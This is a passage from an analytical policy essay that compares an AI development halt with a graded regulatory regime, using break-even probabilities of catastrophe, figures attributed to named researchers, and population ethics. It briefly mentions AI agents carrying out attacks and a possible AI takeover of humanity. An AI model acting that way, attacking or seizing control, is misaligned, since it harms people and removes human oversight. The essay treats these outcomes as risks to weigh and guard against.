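| 50% | +24.5 | +9.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | +40.8 | +18.3 | +3.3 |
| 95% | +53.8 | +25.3 | +6.3 |

The graded regime is better in every column at the researchers' median of 5%, and the halt is better in every column at Yudkowsky's 95%. Between 12% and 53%, where many estimates fall, the answer depends on the column. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 25% likely and expects weak regulation has more reason to want a halt than someone who thinks it is 75% likely and expects strong regulation.

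The risk that remains under the graded regime is a better guide to when a halt wins than *p* is. In the three columns, the halt starts to win when *p* reaches about 12%, 23% and 53%. Those thresholds differ more than fourfold, but the remaining risk at each is nearly the same, at 8.6%, 9.1% and 10.7%. A halt loses eight more points of value than the graded regime, and it can make up that loss only by removing this remaining risk. The result is the same whether the graded regime greatly reduced a large risk or barely reduced a smaller one.

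Greenblatt, for example, put the risk of takeover at 75% with almost no effort and 7% under a ten-year international plan that lets development continue. On the table's figures, a halt would cut the risk to just under 4%. That extra gain of about three points is less than the eight points of lost value, so someone with a very high *p* can still reasonably prefer a graded regime, provided that governments can achieve it.

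The thresholds in the table also depend on how much of a good outcome is lost by halting. If the loss is 20% instead of 10%, the thresholds become 28% and 51% in the first two columns, and in the third no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify a halt.

### Beliefs that come together

People's choices of row and column both depend on their beliefs about alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is close to impossible with present methods will have a high *p*. The same belief implies that a few months of testing achieve little and that an inspector cannot recognise a safe model. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly careful engineering will have a low *p* and expect rules that enforce care to remove most of the risk.

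Take two people who accept all the halt's figures. The optimist puts *p* at 10% and thinks a graded regime removes 80% of the risk. For the optimist, the halt's advantage is

0.10 × (0.95 − 0.80) − 0.08 = −0.065,

a loss of 6.5 points. The pessimist puts *p* at 90% and thinks the graded regime removes only 20%:

0.90 × (0.95 − 0.20) − 0.08 = +0.595,

a gain of 59.5 points. To see how much of this gap comes from *p* alone, the two beliefs can be swapped:

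| | Graded regime removes 80% | Removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10% | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| *p* = 90% | +5.5 | +59.5 |

If the optimist adopted only the pessimist's probability, the result would move by 12 points. Adopting only the pessimist's view of regulation would move it by 6. Adopting both would move it by 66, because each belief multiplies the effect of the other. Debating *p* alone therefore leaves out most of the disagreement.

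The actual camps resemble these two people. Amodei estimates the probability of catastrophe at 10% to 25% and believes that good choices can make the danger very small. When Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, gave his estimate, he said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Lifland, who wants an early pause, doubts that researchers will solve the problem within a year or two even if AI speeds up their work.

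Christiano's change of position is more telling because he contributed so much to the case for graded regimes. In 2023 he thought a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security were much better, and thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. A shorter timeline can change both quantities at once, because it brings the danger closer and leaves regulators less time to notice warning signs and react to them.

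New evidence may not resolve the disagreement between the camps. A year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted the same attacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited as a reason for pacing. People who expect regulation to work see an incident like this as a warning that arrived in time, while those who don't see it as one more failure that the developers neither predicted nor prevented.

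Part of the link between *p* and the effect of regulation is arithmetic. When Gan moves compute from customers to safety research, a 75% risk falls to 51% and a 25% risk falls to 14%. This removes about a third of the first risk and 44% of the second, though the cumulative hazard falls by just under half in both cases. When the cumulative hazard is large, a world that escapes one disaster will probably face another, so halving the hazard does less for the chance of survival. At a starting risk of 95%, the same cut in hazard would remove only about 17% of the risk. A pessimist can therefore agree with an optimist about how well a rule works month by month and still expect it to remove a much smaller share of the total risk.

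Pessimism can also weaken the case for a halt, if researchers make no progress before the halt collapses. For a pessimist, a halt that removed only half the risk would have an advantage of 19 points instead of 59.5, and one that removed less than about 29% of the risk would have no advantage.

The answer also depends on the expected benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the panel put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. But rapid progress would also bring early cures and fast growth. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that a halt gives up 1 point more benefit than a graded regime if progress is slow and 8 points more if it is rapid, and that it removes an extra 35% of the risk in both cases. The extra safety is then worth 0.7 points under slow progress and 3.5 under rapid progress. The halt does worse than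 the graded regime in both cases, and by more where *p* is higher. A high estimate that comes from expecting very capable AI therefore supports a halt less than an equally high estimate that comes from expecting alignment to fail.

### Whose lives count

The value lost from a halt depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. On a person-affecting view, a twenty-year delay is a disaster for the fifth of people alive today who would die during it. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, those deaths are a tiny part of the total.

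Bostrom took the impersonal view when he argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A civilisation that spread through space could use the energy of stars for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of that energy, while a delay of 10 million years, which is one percent of a billion, would waste only a small fraction of it.

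These views can be compared by asking how much extra risk of extinction someone would accept to avoid a one-year delay. Participants in an online discussion gave very different answers. One thought common sense would allow close to one percentage point. Another would accept 0.1 points, mainly because a long delay leaves time for wars and other shocks that might put worse people in charge of AI. Without those dangers, the same person would accept only 0.002 points. A third guessed that society would endorse about 0.01 points.

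The table shows what each answer implies for a halt that delays superintelligence twenty years longer than a graded regime does. The halt again removes 95% of the risk, and the graded regime removes 60%.

| Extra risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay | Loss from twenty years | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 points | 57% |
| 0.1 points | 2 points | 5.7% |
| 0.01 points | 0.2 points | 0.6% |
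| 0.002 points | 0.04 points | 0.1% |
| One ten-millionth of a point (Bostrom, 2003) | 0.000002 points | About 1 in 17.5 million |

The break-even probability falls from more than half to almost zero down the table, even though beliefs about AI stay the same. The top row is close to a pure person-affecting view, since about 1% of the people alive today would die in an average year of a twenty-year halt. Anyone who gives even modest weight to later generations belongs in a lower row, where the researchers' median of 5% is roughly enough, or far more than enough, to justify the halt.

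One supporter of a pause has made the impersonal argument on LessWrong with dollar values. Superintelligence by 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, which would be worth $10²⁶, about the output of a trillion Earths. Waiting until 2100 raises the chance to 70%, but 66 more years of preventable death and suffering subtract $10²⁴. A catastrophe costs $10¹⁸, or a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. The zero point is a future in which AI never becomes smarter than people. The expected values are

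- 2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ − 0.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵
- 2100: 0.7 × (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) − 0.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵.

The catastrophe term is a hundred million times smaller than the prize, so it has no visible effect on the result. The result depends on the assumption that waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. With these values, a rise of only about half a percentage point would be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

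A reader objected that civilisation might collapse for good during the pause. That risk would reverse the result if it were above about 28% before 2100, or above about 8% if waiting raised the chance of success by only 5 points. The calculation also compares a very long pause with a rush. If a graded regime could reach the same 70% chance of success by 2040, it would do better than the pause, because the last 60 years of waiting would not improve the odds.

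On an impersonal view, ordinary delay loses almost nothing, so the case for a halt depends on whether it makes the long-term future safer. A halt that pushed development to a careless rival, or that never ended, could make that future much worse.

### If AI would inherit the future

Matthew Barnett rejects an earlier step in the impersonal argument. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation. If its members had experiences that mattered, an impartial utilitarian would have to count those experiences. Barnett thinks the usual case for delay therefore rests on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians need not share.

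Let *v* be the value of a future run by the AI that replaced humanity, as a fraction of a good human future. Catastrophe now loses only 1 − *v*, and the halt wins if

*p*(1 − *v*)(*r*\_halt − *r*\_graded) > *c*\_halt − *c*\_graded.

If *v* is one half and the lost value is unchanged, each break-even probability doubles, so the 12%, 23% and 53% in the first table become 25%, 46% and more than 100%. If *v* is one, no probability of catastrophe justifies a halt on impersonal grounds.

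But if delay loses as little value as Bostrom claimed in 2003, *v* must be extremely close to one before this matters. If *p* is 10% and the halt removes an extra 35% of the risk, the halt still comes out ahead even when *v* is 0.9999. Barnett's objection depends on the stronger claim that an AI civilisation would be, on average, at least as valuable as a human one, which he does not assert. He argues that the AI future could be much better or much worse, that nobody has good evidence either way, and that we should therefore suspend judgement.

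Critics replied that comparable value is a strong claim that needs support. They argued that AIs would probably not care about the things people care about, so the result would be worse by human standards. Barnett answered that judging by human standards assumes what is in dispute. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, or that misaligned AI would cause great suffering, but he has rarely seen anyone argue either point in detail.

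Waiting may still be better for someone who suspends judgement on whether AIs have experiences. A surviving humanity could study the question and later decide to create a civilisation of AIs, whereas an AI takeover would remove that choice before anyone knew whether AIs have experiences.

If the distant future cancels out, the decision depends on the interests of people alive today, and Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for them. He thinks delay is rational for someone who sees a high probability that AI will wipe out humanity, such as above 50%, and that acceleration makes more sense for someone who puts the risk below about 15%, which leaves a large range in between. The value of *p* matters more on this view than on Bostrom's older one, under which a tiny probability is enough to justify delay.

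### When the probability is a guess

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the risk at 10% to 20% and then told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess", as quoted by Axios. Survey evidence supports this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had a response rate of 15% and warns that its participants have no special skill at forecasting. It also cites an experiment in which two ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI produced answers nearly a million times apart, with much lower estimates from those who were shown the odds of other unlikely events first.

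Agreement among estimates does not prove that they are accurate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same question about existential risk that human researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models were probably trained on published surveys, and nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

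A rough estimate of *p* can be enough to choose a policy, because the choice depends only on whether *p* is above or below a threshold. Irving says his 50% isn't meant to be precise, and that it reflects his view that several basic questions about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. In the first column of the sensitivity table, his estimate could be off by a factor of four and a halt would still be the best option, while in the third, an error of a few points would change the answer. Better estimates of what a given regime would achieve, which safety research and trial enforcement might supply, would help most people more than better estimates of *p*.

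Someone who is unsure between several values of *p* should use their average if everything else in the formula is fixed, so uncertainty about *p* does not by itself favour either side. The average is often well above the typical answer. Against a graded regime that removes 30% of the risk, the researchers' median of 5% makes the halt worse by 4.8 points, while their mean of 16.2% makes it better by 2.5. The mean treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, including the few whose very high estimates pull it up, while the median ignores how high those estimates are. The mean is the right kind of number for an expected-value calculation, but someone with good reason to distrust the highest estimates could give them less weight.

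Averaging *p* and the effectiveness of the graded regime separately gives the wrong answer when the two are correlated. Suppose someone gives the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier example an even chance of being right. The average *p* is 50%, and on average the graded regime removes 50% of the risk. Putting these averages into the formula gives the halt an advantage of 14.5 points. Calculating the advantage in each case and then averaging the results, which is the correct method, gives 26.5 points. The correct figure is higher because the graded regime removes the smallest share of the risk in the case where the risk is highest.

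For the same reason, a small chance that the pessimist is right can outweigh a large chance that the optimist is right. The halt breaks even when the pessimist has about a 10% chance of being right. The average *p* is then only 18%, and the graded regime removes 74% of the risk on average, which would seem to favour the graded regime comfortably. If the halt removes only half the risk in the pessimist's world, the break-even chance rises to about 25%.

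This assumes that governments must choose before they find out who is right. If the pessimist is right, governments using a graded regime might recognise it in time and switch to a halt. If they had a 50% chance of doing so, an immediate halt would be the better choice only if the pessimist's chance of being right were above about 18%, instead of 10%.
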